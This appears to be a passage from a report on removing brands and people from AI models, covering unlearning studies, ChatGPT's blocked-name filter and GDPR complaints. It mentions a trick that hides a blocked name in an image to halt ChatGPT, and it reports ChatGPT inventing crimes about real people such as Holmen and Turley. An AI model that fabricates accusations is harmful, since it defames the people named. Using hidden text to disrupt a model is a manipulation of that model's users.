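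MUTE may also suppress brands other than its targets. With its instructions in place, the share of answers naming any brand fell from 72–79% to 14–16%. Ożóg and colleagues present this as evidence of selective removal, but elsewhere they describe the same measure as a warning sign of broad suppression. The second reading is more convincing, because a model that avoids Pepsi should still be able to recommend Coca-Cola. Their questions about retained knowledge cover topics such as airbags, not rival companies.

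Each instruction covers one brand, and the study does not test several together. Anyone who runs the model can delete the instruction, as with other restrictions outside the weights.

### Recognising a brand and infringing a trademark

Ożóg and colleagues say they want to stop unnecessary mentions of brands, not relevant ones. But one of their prompts asks which brand is associated with Elon Musk, and the correct answer, Tesla, counts as a failure. Mentioning Steve Jobs also counts as a failure when the target is Apple, as does mentioning a "rear-engine sports car" when the target is Porsche. A low score on this test partly reflects how often the model withholds true and lawful information.

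Trademark infringement usually requires a commercial use that is likely to confuse buyers, so recognisability alone doesn't establish it. The likelihood of confusion depends on the goods, the buyers and how the seller presents the sign, which can't be assessed by a judge model from a picture alone. A recognisable illustration of a BMW is probably lawful in a magazine article about road safety, but might not be on the packaging of unlicensed car parts. Trade dress law doesn't protect a verbal description of a bottle, although a slogan can be a trademark.

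Dilution law is closer to what the benchmarks measure, because it protects famous marks even when nobody is confused. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that linking a famous mark to shoddy products or an unsavoury setting can count as dilution, but the use must be commercial. Malarz and colleagues partly justify their benchmark with Apple's reported rule that film villains may not use its products. Apple can make that a condition of a product-placement deal, but trademark law gives it no general right to decide who holds an iPhone in a picture.

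A low brand residual would be useful evidence if fidelity stayed high and the prompts did not ask for the brand. It would show that a service rarely puts trademarks into pictures for users who did not want them. Early versions of Stable Diffusion did put Getty's watermarks into such pictures. A low residual would not show that any particular picture is free of infringement, because a design can be confusingly similar to a trademark without being identical to it. In 2008 an American jury found that shoes with two and four stripes, sold by the retailer Payless, infringed Adidas's three-stripe mark. A judge model that has to choose between "Adidas" and "no brand" could reasonably label a four-striped shoe "no brand".

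## Experiments on making language models forget a person

Information about a person is spread across many texts, so a company removing it from a language model can't list the exact words the model should stop reproducing, as it could for a single document. Facts about the actor Jackie Chan, for example, appear in reviews, interviews and other people's biographies. Many different questions can also lead to the same fact. A model can connect Chan with *Rush Hour* whether the user asks about his career, the film or a martial artist from Hong Kong who became a Hollywood star.

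Many of these facts also concern other people. Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, asked models who Chan's co-stars were in the "Three Brothers" films of the 1980s (Sammo Hung and Yuen Biao). Once a company has removed Chan from a model, the model should no longer answer this question, but it should still be able to identify Hung and Yuen.

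### From Harry Potter to real people

An early experiment dealt with fictional people. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich trained Llama 2, an open language model, to continue passages from the Harry Potter books with generic text instead of details from the stories. This worked well by their own measure of how familiar the model was with the books. In 2024, Lynch and colleagues tested the retrained model in other ways and found that it answered questions about the books roughly as well as the original did.

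Two benchmarks from 2024 made such tests more systematic. TOFU, by Maini and colleagues, contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on this material and then try to make it forget some of the authors. Because the authors appear nowhere else, researchers can compare the result with a model that never saw the ones to be forgotten. *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of the methods Maini's team tried removed authors completely without making the model worse.

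RWKU, by Jin and colleagues, uses 100 real famous people whom models already know from ordinary training. Its prompts include fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions, and "adversarial" questions that try to get around the removal. Other prompts cover closely connected facts that the model should keep. The recall score is the share of the correct answer's words that appear, in the same order, in the model's answer. RWKU is closer to a real removal request than TOFU, but it has no reference model trained without data about the person.

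Most unlearning methods train on a forget set, a list of sentences or questions that the model should no longer complete or answer. A 2025 study by Ma and colleagues, cited in *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that many methods remove the listed items but not the underlying knowledge about the person. A model may stop completing "Jackie Chan was born in" and still give his birthplace when a user asks differently. The results also depended heavily on the quality of the list, so a company has to find out what its model knows about a person before writing one.

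### Measuring which facts a model knows

*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) presents a way to measure what a model has learned about a given person. The method starts with a true statement, such as "Jane Doe's profession is biologist", and substitutes 100 other occupations for the correct one. If the model assigns the true version the highest probability, after a correction for what it would predict anyway, the fact counts as learned.

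Let N be the negative log-likelihood, which is lower for sentences that the model considers more likely. For a name h and a possible value v, the score is:

s = [N(g, v) − N(h, v)] − α · average of [N(g, v) − N(h′, v)]

Here g is a generic subject, "this person", and h′ is one of several scrambled versions of the name, such as "Enaj Doe". Staufer sets α to 1, which makes the generic term cancel out:

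s = average of N(h′, v) − N(h, v)

The score therefore measures how much more likely the statement is after the real name than after a similar-looking one. Suppose the model gives "biologist" a probability of 4% after Jane Doe's name and 1% after each scrambled version. The score is then ln 4 (about 1.39) plus an amount that is the same for every occupation.

Staufer tested 15 models on 200 people, half with a large web presence and half with a small one. The facts were each person's occupation, language, birthplace, gender and citizenship, each phrased 11 ways. On a strict count, Llama 3.1 8B had learned 38.8% of the facts about well-known people and 22.4% of those about lesser-known people. The paper describes this count both as the share of phrasings that succeed and as a requirement that all 11 succeed, so it is unclear exactly what these percentages mean. On a lenient count, which requires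 only one phrasing to succeed, the figure for well-known people was above 80%, but chance alone would produce about 10% if the phrasings were independent.

The choice of count affects how much a company has to remove. Staufer suggests that the lenient count may be closer to the GDPR, which covers data that someone could retrieve by reasonably foreseeable means. A user who gets a birthplace from only one of 11 phrasings has still retrieved it.

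The method may also count some guesses as knowledge. A model can guess an Italian birthplace from an Italian name, but a scrambled version of the name may no longer look Italian, so the correction could miss such guesses. All 200 people also have entries in Wikidata, a public database, and the five facts are fairly harmless. The test would have to cover private citizens and facts such as addresses or convictions to resemble many real complaints.

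### Letting the model write the list

Li and colleagues get the forget set from the model itself. Their method, MAGE, needs only a name or a short description, so people don't have to send a company the very facts they want it to remove. This also makes it harder for someone to slip another person's data into a request. For the famous people in RWKU, the method works as follows:

1. It asks the model about the person ten times and keeps the names, works and other items that appear in at least two answers.
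2. It asks about each of these items in connection with the person and adds what it finds. The result is a graph in which stronger links join items that the model mentions together more often.
3. It follows 200 random paths through the graph, favouring strong links and items it has not yet visited.
4. For each link along a path, the model writes a short statement and turns it into a question whose answer is the person. One example is "Which artist released Blank Space in 2014?", with the answer "Taylor Swift".
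5. It writes similar questions about connected people, such as Ed Sheeran, which the model should still be able to answer.

A developer can use the two sets of questions with any standard unlearning method. Mapping one famous person takes about 88 rounds of questions on average, or roughly 900 queries.

Li and colleagues tested the lists on eight people with Llama 2 7B. One of the training methods was NPO, which makes the listed answers less likely than they were in the original model. With MAGE's list, NPO reduced the recall score for the targets from 67.8 to 33.0 out of 100. A list that GPT-4o wrote from Wikipedia pages reduced it to 36.9. When the model wrote its own questions and answers about each person, without the graph, the score didn't fall.

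The NPO run, which did not use the questions about connected people, also lowered the score for connected facts from 69.0 to 40.4 and accuracy on general trivia questions from 40.6% to 16.6%. Another training method, which did use those questions, kept the score for connected facts at 58.4 but left the target score at 48.6. The researchers say that MAGE preserves the model's overall usefulness, but the trivia results do not support this.

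Another of their tests raises doubts about what the training removes. They replaced between 0% and 100% of the correct items in the forget set with false ones, and the results hardly changed. They conclude that whether the items match the model's own associations matters more than whether they are accurate. The training may also mainly teach the model to avoid the target's name, whatever the question, since that name is the answer to every question.

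### Editing a person's facts together

Han and colleagues edit the weights directly with a method called consistency-aware editing (CAE), which changes the model's feed-forward layers. These layers add attributes to a name as the model processes a sentence. CAE takes facts about the person from Wikidata, turns them into sentences and has a language model paraphrase them. It then records the internal vector, or key, that each sentence produces at the last token of the person's name, and selects the keys that best cover the variation among them. About 70 sentences per person were enough.

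For each sentence, the method looks for a small change to the internal state that makes the model answer "unknown". Earlier editing methods do this separately for every fact, so the changes can point in different directions and partly cancel out. CAE adds a penalty that keeps each altered state close to the average of the previous ones. It then calculates the change to a layer's weights in one step, using the least-squares formula that UCE uses for image models. Keys for the person's facts replace the targets' embeddings, and keys from 100,000 random facts replace the retained concepts. CAE therefore has the same difficulty as UCE with closely related concepts.

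The researchers removed each of RWKU's 100 people from a separate copy of the model. The table shows average recall scores for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Facts about the target | Connected facts |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 67.9 | 79.7 |
| Unlearning through the prompt | 12.0 | 19.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 62.4 | 79.5 |
| MEMIT | 31.9 | 72.2 |
| NPO | 22.5 | 66.0 |
| CAE | 19.8 | 64.7 |

Unlearning through the prompt, which does not change the model's weights, removed the most information about the target but also removed most of the connected facts. AlphaEdit, the null-space method for language models, preserved connected facts almost perfectly but removed almost nothing about the target.

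CAE best balanced removal and retention, but its average score across the two was less than a point higher than NPO's. Its clearer advantage is that it needs less data and computing power than retraining all the weights. The consistency penalty may not contribute much, since varying its strength from 0.01 to 0.2 made little difference.

### Weakening a person's activation signature

In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) start from the network's internal activity instead of a list of facts. They ask the model many questions about a person and record the activity of its feed-forward layers. They then subtract the average activity for other people and control prompts, and call the resulting direction the person's activation signature.

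They then insert a small module that splits the model's internal state into a part along the signature and a part at right angles to it. The module shrinks the first part and leaves the second unchanged. The strength of this effect depends on a gate:

gate = σ(1.6(z − 3))

Here σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and z is how many standard deviations the state's match with the signature is above the average. The gate is about 4% open at z = 1 and 96% open at z = 5, so most unrelated prompts should pass through almost unchanged.

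Anyone with the weights could delete this module, just as they could delete the gates for image models. The researchers therefore train a small addition to the weights to imitate the module. Training rewards the model for giving more probability to the answers it produces with the module than to its original ones, and penalises it for giving any probability to parts of the person's name. The whole process takes about 15 hours on one GPU for Llama 3.1 8B.

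In the main test, with ten singers and rappers and the band Queen as targets, the model named the target in only 1.1% of its answers. But RWKU's prompts gave weaker results for four of the singers. The recall score fell from 74.2 to 36.2 on direct questions and from 78.8 to 60.1 on fill-in-the-blank sentences. Taylor Swift's fill-in-the-blank score fell only from 90 to 80. A low naming rate therefore doesn't show that the model has lost the facts about the target.

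The researchers also acknowledge that the method can suppress other musicians nobody asked to remove. Most general abilities changed little, but accuracy fell by about four points on a test of yes-or-no questions and on one of social reasoning.

### Removing only some facts

A person may want a model to forget their address but keep their list of films. Savelli and colleagues tested this kind of selective forgetting with FAME, a benchmark of 1,000 invented actors and directors with 20 facts each. They compared five unlearning methods with a reference model they retrained without the removed material.

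On the larger of the two models, the most successful method trained the model to give answers such as "I don't know". Removing whole people reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 49.2 to 32.4, close to the reference model's 29.2. Removing only some of each person's facts reduced it from 47.6 to 39.5, compared with 29.6 for the reference model. The method closed 84% of the gap to the reference model for whole people but only 45% for selected facts, probably because a refusal tied to the name can remove a whole person, while selective removal has to distinguish between questions about the same person.

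### Removing people one after another

Most of these experiments start from a fresh copy of the model for each person, which a company with many requests could not do. Han and colleagues also removed five people from Llama 3 8B, one after another. The table shows each person's recall score after each removal. Bold marks the people already removed.

| Removed so far | First person | Bruce Lee | Jackie Chan | Fourth person | Fifth person |
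|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 75 | 87 | 81 | 85 | 73 |
| One | **11** | 86 | 79 | 83 | 70 |
| Two | **12** | **11** | 57 | 76 | 70 |
| Three | **9** | **6** | **9** | 26 | 66 |
| Four | **8** | **6** | **10** | **8** | 67 |
| Five | **7** | **6** | **7** | **11** | **12** |

The researchers point out that the model did not regain its knowledge of removed people after later removals, but they say less about the damage to people who had not yet been removed. After Lee's removal, Chan's score fell from 79 to 57, perhaps because both are martial-arts actors. After Chan's removal, the fourth person's score fell from 76 to 26 before anyone had requested that person's removal. Removing people one after another can therefore seriously damage the model's knowledge of others after only three requests.

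Mahmood and colleagues found a similar effect when they removed two groups of five people, one after the other. The first group, which included Barack Obama, Beyoncé and Muhammad Ali, stayed removed after the second round. But the first round had already reduced the share of answers naming someone in the second group from 80% to 57%. For Angelina Jolie it fell from 83% to 33%, while for Taylor Swift it didn't change. These figures are rough because, judging by the rates, the researchers appear to have used only six prompts per person.

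In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer sequence of 300 requests. The requests came from 600 invented texts. One third of these texts contained personal information and the rest imitated copyrighted or harmful material, so the requests were not for 300 people.

Their method, FIT, takes three precautions against a gradual collapse:

- **Filtering:** it skips passages that largely repeat earlier requests. "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob" look alike but concern different people, so a second test checks whether leaving a passage out would noticeably change the model's error on the request.
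- **Choice of method:** it estimates how strongly the model depends on the material, and uses a gentler unlearning method when the dependence is strong.
- **Choice of layers:** it changes only the quarter of the layers that matter most for the request.

The researchers compared each model with a reference model trained only on the texts to be kept. If F measures how well the edited model reproduces the removed texts, and F₀ does the same for the reference, the removal score is:

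max(0, 1 − |F/F₀ − 1|)

A perfect match scores 1. After 300 requests on Llama 3 8B, FIT scored 0.73 for removal and 0.71 on the corresponding measure for the retained texts. The best of the earlier methods scored 0.64 and 0.63. With FIT, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 65.6%, almost the same as the reference model's 66.0%. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to get the removed texts wrong, scored zero on both measures, and its MMLU accuracy of 24.4% was no better than guessing.

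A removal score of 0.73 is ambiguous because the formula gives the same score whether the edited model reproduces the removed texts 27% better than the reference or 27% worse. Only the first case would matter to someone who had asked for removal.

### Rephrased and translated questions

Both weight-editing studies tested whether indirect questions bring the facts back. In the table, the CAE figures are recall scores. The activation-signature figures are the share of prompts for which the answer revealed the target or used enough related words, or the model gave those words a high enough probability. Both columns use Llama 3.1 8B.

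| Kind of question | CAE | Activation signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 72.5 → 9.8 | 77.1% → 12.9% |
| A nickname or synonym instead of the name | 85.6 → 23.4 | 88.9% → 22.5% |
| A fact or description that points to the person | 93.5 → 25.9 | 69.7% → 21.3% |
| In another language | 56.7 → 21.4 | 84.5% → 32.8% |

Among these four kinds, changing the language preserved the largest share of the original score or rate. CAE left 38% of the original score and activation signatures left 39% of the original rate, even though the studies used different people and measures. On Llama 3, the older model, CAE left half the score for questions in other languages. The translated prompts for activation signatures also used indirect clues, so language was not the only change. Prompts that pressed the model for a specific answer revealed the target even more often, in 34.1% of cases.

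FAME covers English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, but each invented person appears in only one language. It can show whether a method works in several languages, but not whether a question in French brings back information that a company removed in English. Savelli and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Choi and colleagues, which found that unlearning in one language does not necessarily carry over to others. A company that serves several countries therefore has to test a removal in each language.

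### Telling suppression from removal

A model that refuses to answer may still contain the facts. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey by some of the researchers behind FIT, distinguishes suppression, which blocks an output but may leave the information's influence recoverable, from removal, which eliminates that influence. The strictest standard, exact unlearning, requires that the edited weights could equally have come from retraining without the data.

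Measuring the probabilities of words that a model does not write can reveal associations hidden by a refusal. Mahmood and colleagues add up the probabilities of up to ten words associated with the person over the first ten steps of an answer, then divide the total by the same figure for the unedited model. With their editing method, this ratio fell below 0.06 on five of the ten models they tested. On four others, the answers rarely named the target but the ratio rose above 1, so checking only the answers would have missed that the associated words had become more probable. For Qwen 8B, the ratio was 11, although the name appeared in only 3.3% of answers.

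The researchers describe the ratio as a sign of activity inside the model, but it measures probabilities at the output. Their training directly penalises the probability of the target's name, and the test can use parts of the name when it has too few other words. A low ratio may therefore partly show that the model has learned to avoid the name.

Another test, called membership inference, uses a model's behaviour to infer whether it was trained on a particular text. In FAME, the larger model trained to answer "I don't know" gave answers much like the reference model's by the overlap score, but it scored 0.868 on the membership test, compared with 0.507 for the reference, where 0.5 is chance. The refusals also suggest that the model has been edited. When Savelli and colleagues asked for the birth date of an invented actor called Monica Hughes, the reference model made one up, while the edited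 model answered that it was not well-versed in the subject. CAE also trains models to answer "unknown", so its refusals may reveal the editing too.

When a model is asked for a real person's birth date, refusing is usually better than inventing one, because an invented date would be a new false statement about that person. A company that makes its model answer as if it knew nothing about the person could replace a privacy complaint with a complaint about accuracy.

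Membership tests are also less informative for real people. In Mahmood and colleagues' experiment, the test score fell from 0.565 to 0.514 after editing, but the test had barely worked on the unedited model. FAME's test works better because the researchers had recently trained the models several times on FAME's biographies.

Another test is whether the removed information returns after a small change to the weights. In *FIT to Forget*, the researchers trained the edited models further on retained or unrelated texts, and separately rounded their weights to four bits, a common way to make a model smaller. FIT had the best removal score after the rounding and after training on a mixture of both kinds of text. None of the further training used the removed material, so the test doesn't show whether a model retrained on a few facts about the person would recall the rest.

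Even completely removing information about a person from a model's weights may not stop a chatbot from producing it. According to the survey, the same information can survive in stored conversations, search indexes and other sources that the system consults. For example, a chatbot that searches the web can still find a person's biography after it has been removed from the model.

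## Blocked names and erasure complaints at chatbot companies

A company that runs its own chatbot can stop any answer that contains a person's name without removing information about that person from the model's weights. OpenAI did this in ChatGPT for at least six names. The practice became widely known in late November 2024, when users noticed that the chatbot could not write "David Mayer".

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

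Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) tested names that users had collected on social media. Whenever one of them appeared in any context, ChatGPT replied "I'm unable to produce a response" or "There was an error generating a response" and ended the chat. According to ZME Science, ChatGPT would talk freely about "David de Rothschild" and crashed only when it began to type exactly "David Mayer". Some users suspected de Rothschild of being behind the block because his full name is David Mayer de Rothschild.

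The names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models. The restriction was therefore an output filter in ChatGPT, and the model could still write every name on the list.

Some reasons in the table come from *Ars Technica* and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*. Others come from *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, a New York Times article reprinted in Deccan Herald.

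| Blocked name | Who it is | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT wrote that he had gone to prison for bribery; he had in fact exposed misconduct |
| Jonathan Turley | American law professor | ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment claim against him |
| Guido Scorza | Italian data protection expert | Wrote about using the GDPR to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted |
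| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor | Unknown; he says he never asked for a block |
| David Faber | American news anchor | Unknown |
| David Mayer | Many people | OpenAI says a tool flagged the name by mistake |

OpenAI would not discuss individual cases. A spokesperson said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy, and that the tool had wrongly flagged "David Mayer" for this. By 3 December ChatGPT could write that name again, but the other five names still produced errors. The mistake involved one name on the list, and OpenAI did not say that it would stop blocking names.

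*Ars Technica* suggests the filter may have begun in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements about Hood. *Techdirt* rightly objects that the reasons given for the other names are speculation. A lawsuit was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a name to be blocked. Turley said he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him, while ChatGPT did not block the name of Mark Walters, who had filed a defamation suit against OpenAI in 2023.

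The American cartoonist Ted Rall reports in *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies* that ChatGPT blocked his name too. He had asked in a 2023 newspaper article whether he could sue over false statements the chatbot had made about him. His account of the block is undated, but a reader commented on it in April 2025, so OpenAI was probably still blocking names several months after the David Mayer episode.

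### Cheap, exact and crude

Adding a name to such a filter requires no training and cannot damage the model's information about anyone else. Removing a name is just as easy. OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer" about a week after users began discussing the block.

A name filter would get an almost perfect erase-and-retain score because the usual test lists give every person a different name, but real people share names. *Ars Technica* estimates that hundreds or thousands of people are called David Mayer, and points out that a teacher with a student of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. *Techdirt* calls the method neither sustainable nor scalable. The obstacle is that each common name on the list restricts everyone else who has it, since a computer can easily check thousands of names.

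One of those David Mayers was a theatre professor in Manchester whose name had been used as an alias by a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list. The professor's family said the confusion had disrupted his travel and frozen his payments until he died in 2023, aged 94. OpenAI would not say whether this was connected to the block.

Entrepreneur reported that after the fix, ChatGPT answered a question about David Mayer by saying that the name could refer to several people and asking which one the user meant. A restriction could likewise apply only once the conversation has established which person the user means. But software would then have to identify the person from the conversation, and it would sometimes get this wrong.

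Other people can also trigger a name filter deliberately. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, put "David Mayer" in faint lettering on an image of an equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image, and a user who had not noticed the lettering would not have known why. *Ars Technica* suggests that website owners could keep ChatGPT from reading their pages by adding a blocked name to the text, though it did not test this.

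The filter does not remove any facts. An answer about "the Australian mayor who exposed bribery" can identify Hood without containing his name, and programs that use the API can still get the name. Rall found that questions about who wrote one of his books or won one of his prizes got either a refusal or a false answer. A name filter alone would not explain the false answers, which may be the model's usual errors.

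Blocking a name probably works better against an invented story than against a true secret. An invented murder conviction harms a particular man only if readers can connect it with him, and they usually need his name to do that. A true story often contains enough other details to identify the person.

Blocking a name can do more harm than the original error to people who want others to find them. Turley, quoted by 404 Media, said the invented accusation concerned a trip that never took place and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. Blocking his name stopped ChatGPT from repeating the accusation, but also from discussing his work. Turley called it "chilling" for academics to be falsely accused and then effectively erased.

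### Complaints about invented facts

On 20 March 2025 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb (2025) complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen. Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. He has never been accused of a crime, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons, and the age gap between the two boys in the story was close to the real one. Holmen told the BBC that some people think "there is no smoke without fire" (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*).

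According to the complaint, OpenAI sent Holmen a template reply. The complaint relies on the GDPR's accuracy principle, which requires an organisation to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay. It asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also asks for a temporary limit on the use of his data and suggests a fine.

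By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web, and noyb accepts that this may have made the murder story less likely to reappear. But the original conversation still existed, and noyb argues that the false claim may also remain in the training data, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025). If ChatGPT invented the story, the claim was probably not in its original training data, so deleting documents about Holmen might not have prevented it. Because his full name is rare, a filter on it would stop ChatGPT from repeating the story about him and would affect few other people, but it would not produce the accurate answers he wants.

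An earlier complaint, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth. Max Schrems, the privacy campaigner behind noyb, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. ChatGPT repeatedly gave him incorrect dates instead of indicating that it lacked the information, according to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024). According to noyb, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date on the grounds that correction was impossible, and did not disclose where its data on him came from.

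OpenAI's answer has some technical basis. In the FAME experiments with invented actors, unlearning selected facts worked much less well than unlearning whole people. But a company that can't correct a birth date could still train its model to respond "I don't know" when asked for it, or check answers for claims about that person's birthday. Blocking every mention of Schrems's name would be excessive because it would also hide his public work.

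Regulators have not settled what a company must do. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that Poland's authority had received a complaint about invented biographical details, and France's had received at least five complaints about ChatGPT. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. The court had not published its reasons, and the Italian authority could still appeal.

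At that point, no other European authority had published a final decision on the period when ChatGPT was launched. Even the Italian decision would have been a limited precedent for Holmen, because none of the violations that Cross-Border Data Forum lists concerns a false statement about a person. Those violations are the lack of a legal basis for training, poor information for users, a data breach that OpenAI failed to report properly, and missing age checks.

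Part of the delay may come from a dispute over which country's regulator is responsible. Once a company has its main European establishment in Ireland, the Irish authority usually leads cross-border cases, and a task force of European regulators said that pending cases about continuing violations should move there. To avoid this, the Holmen complaint was filed against OpenAI's American company, on the grounds that the Dublin office mostly handles sales and does not decide how the model uses personal data.

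Regulators have had more effect through informal pressure. A temporary Italian ban in 2023 led OpenAI, within weeks, to add a privacy notice, an age check and a way to opt out of training. After talks with the Irish authority, Meta spent nearly a year on hold with its plan to train on Europeans' public posts, then resumed in May 2025 with safeguards that included output filtering. These measures affect what enters training and what reaches users, but they do not remove information about a particular person from a trained model.

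### Whether the weights contain personal data

Deleting a chat or blocking an answer does not settle whether a company's model contains personal data. If the weights do contain personal data, keeping or publishing them is also processing under the GDPR, and an erasure request may apply to them.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data. The authority considers that tokens and the numerical relationships between them lack the link to an individual that would make them personal data. On this view, people can demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself. Training could still break data protection law, but that would not automatically make later use of the model unlawful.

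OpenAI takes a similar position. The April 2025 version of its *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* compares the models to a teacher who has learned from books and can explain ideas without reproducing the text. It says the models "do not store or retain copies" of their training data. *Techdirt* likewise says it makes little sense to delete someone's data from ChatGPT because ChatGPT is not a database.

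This does not settle the question, because the GDPR protects information about people in any form, and a model can retain a fact without keeping the sentence it came from. OpenAI acknowledges on the same page that models may learn from personal information to recognise public figures. The Munich court that found song lyrics in OpenAI's models also held that something stored as numbers can still be a copy, although it was applying copyright law.

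The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, rejected a general exemption in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. Authorities must instead assess each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

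By this test, a model that states a living politician's birthplace in answer to an ordinary question probably contains personal data. A model could contain nothing about Holmen and still falsely state that he committed a crime. Under both views, that answer is personal data, so the result is the same. The views differ most when the model has learned something true.

Suppose a model has learned a private citizen's old conviction. If the Hamburg authority is right that model weights contain no personal data, the company can comply by reliably keeping the conviction out of its chatbot's answers, and it can publish the weights without passing on personal data. If the weights do contain personal data, the company might also have to change them, and so might anyone who already has a copy.

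In its opinion, the Board lists techniques that try to remove or suppress personal data after training among the possible safeguards, but it does not prescribe a way to remove one person from a model. It also says that authorities could, in some cases, order the deletion of an unlawfully developed model. Complete erasure would be very hard to prove without retraining, because unlearning methods often leave facts that rephrased or translated questions can recover. The Board's standard of insignificant likelihood is less strict, so effective unlearning combined with filters might satisfy it.

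### What companies offer people who complain

OpenAI now has a form for removing personal data from ChatGPT's answers. According to its *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, people can use the form if information about them is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate, and they don't need an account. They have to provide the details that appear, links to the chats, their reasons and proof of identity. An authorised representative can also apply.

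OpenAI weighs each request against freedom of expression and the public interest. It considers the person's role in public life, the age and sensitivity of the information, and whether the person was a child at the time. For criminal allegations, it also considers how the case ended. A court decision showing that the information is wrong can weigh in favour of removal. But OpenAI says it cannot independently investigate disputed facts, so someone like Holmen might have to find evidence that a crime never happened.

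On the page, OpenAI promises to keep particular information out of ChatGPT's responses, which is narrower and more useful than blocking a whole name. OpenAI does not explain there whether it does this with a filter, an instruction or further training, and it gives no test for whether the information returns when a user rephrases the question. A successful request does not remove anything from search engines or other websites.

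The August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* is more guarded about false statements. It says the company considers requests to correct or remove them in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". European regulators' ChatGPT task force had already said in May 2024 that technical impossibility does not excuse a failure to comply with the GDPR. OpenAI's policy also says the company keeps a record of erasure requests to show that it complied. A filter likewise has to store some form of the name it blocks.

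Google offers a comparable route for its Gemini chatbot. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, in a section updated in October 2026, says that privacy laws may give people the right to object to the processing of their data or to have inaccurate data in Gemini's answers corrected. They can submit a request through the help centre or choose "Report legal issue" below an answer. The second option lets people report a false statement directly from the answer, but only once they have seen it.

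It is hard to tell from the companies' published figures how often these procedures work. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 751,976 deletion requests worldwide in 2024, of which the company denied 12,728, or 1.7%. The company also received 76,626 correction requests and denied 1,066. It answered both kinds in less than 72 hours on average. But the totals combine requests to remove information from ChatGPT's answers with requests about users' own accounts, and the requests counted as "completed" include those that OpenAI granted only in part.

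Other reports have the same gap. Google's *California Privacy Rights Report* lists about 58.1 million uses of its activity-deletion tool in 2024, but these concern users' own histories. xAI's *CCPA Transparency Report* shows that the company, which makes the Grok chatbot, received 65 deletion requests from Californians through its privacy team in 2025 and completed all of them. It received no correction requests. The report does not show whether any of the deletion requests concerned Grok's answers.

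If 1% of OpenAI's deletion requests in 2024 had concerned what ChatGPT says about someone, that would have been about 7,500 requests, more than three times the number of targets in the largest removal experiment.

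## Restrictions at image and video services, and outside tests of them

A chatbot company can search a finished answer for a person's name, but a video rarely contains one. To keep an actor out of its videos, a service has to recognise a face or a voice, or work out from the request what the video will show. Within days of the launches of OpenAI's Sora 2 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, which both generate video with sound, users were making videos of famous people and characters without permission. Both companies promised stricter controls after complaints. The complaints are well documented, but the companies have said little about how the controls work.

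### Three rules at Sora

OpenAI launched Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with an invitation-only app for making and sharing videos. Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* explains that new users recorded themselves speaking and filmed themselves from several angles. A feature called a cameo then let them decide whether other people could put them in videos. Different rules applied to characters and dead celebrities.

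| Who or what | Rule at launch | First change |
|---|---|---|
| Living people | Only with their consent | Stronger controls, announced on 20 October |
| Fictional characters | Allowed unless the owner opted out | Owners would have to opt in, announced within days |
| Dead public figures | Allowed | Martin Luther King Jr. blocked on 16 October; other estates may ask for the same |

The change from an opt-out to an opt-in rule for characters makes the technical task much harder. Instead of needing only a list of the characters whose owners have objected, a service has to block every protected character whose owner hasn't agreed, including those nobody has told it about. It also has to recognise characters the user doesn't name, since He and colleagues found that a description alone can produce a character.

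The consent rule for living people has the same difficulty. OpenAI can easily control a cameo because it stores the recording and knows who may use it. But a video model can also learn famous people's appearance from its training data and generate them without a cameo. To enforce the consent rule, a blocklist would have to include everyone who has not agreed.

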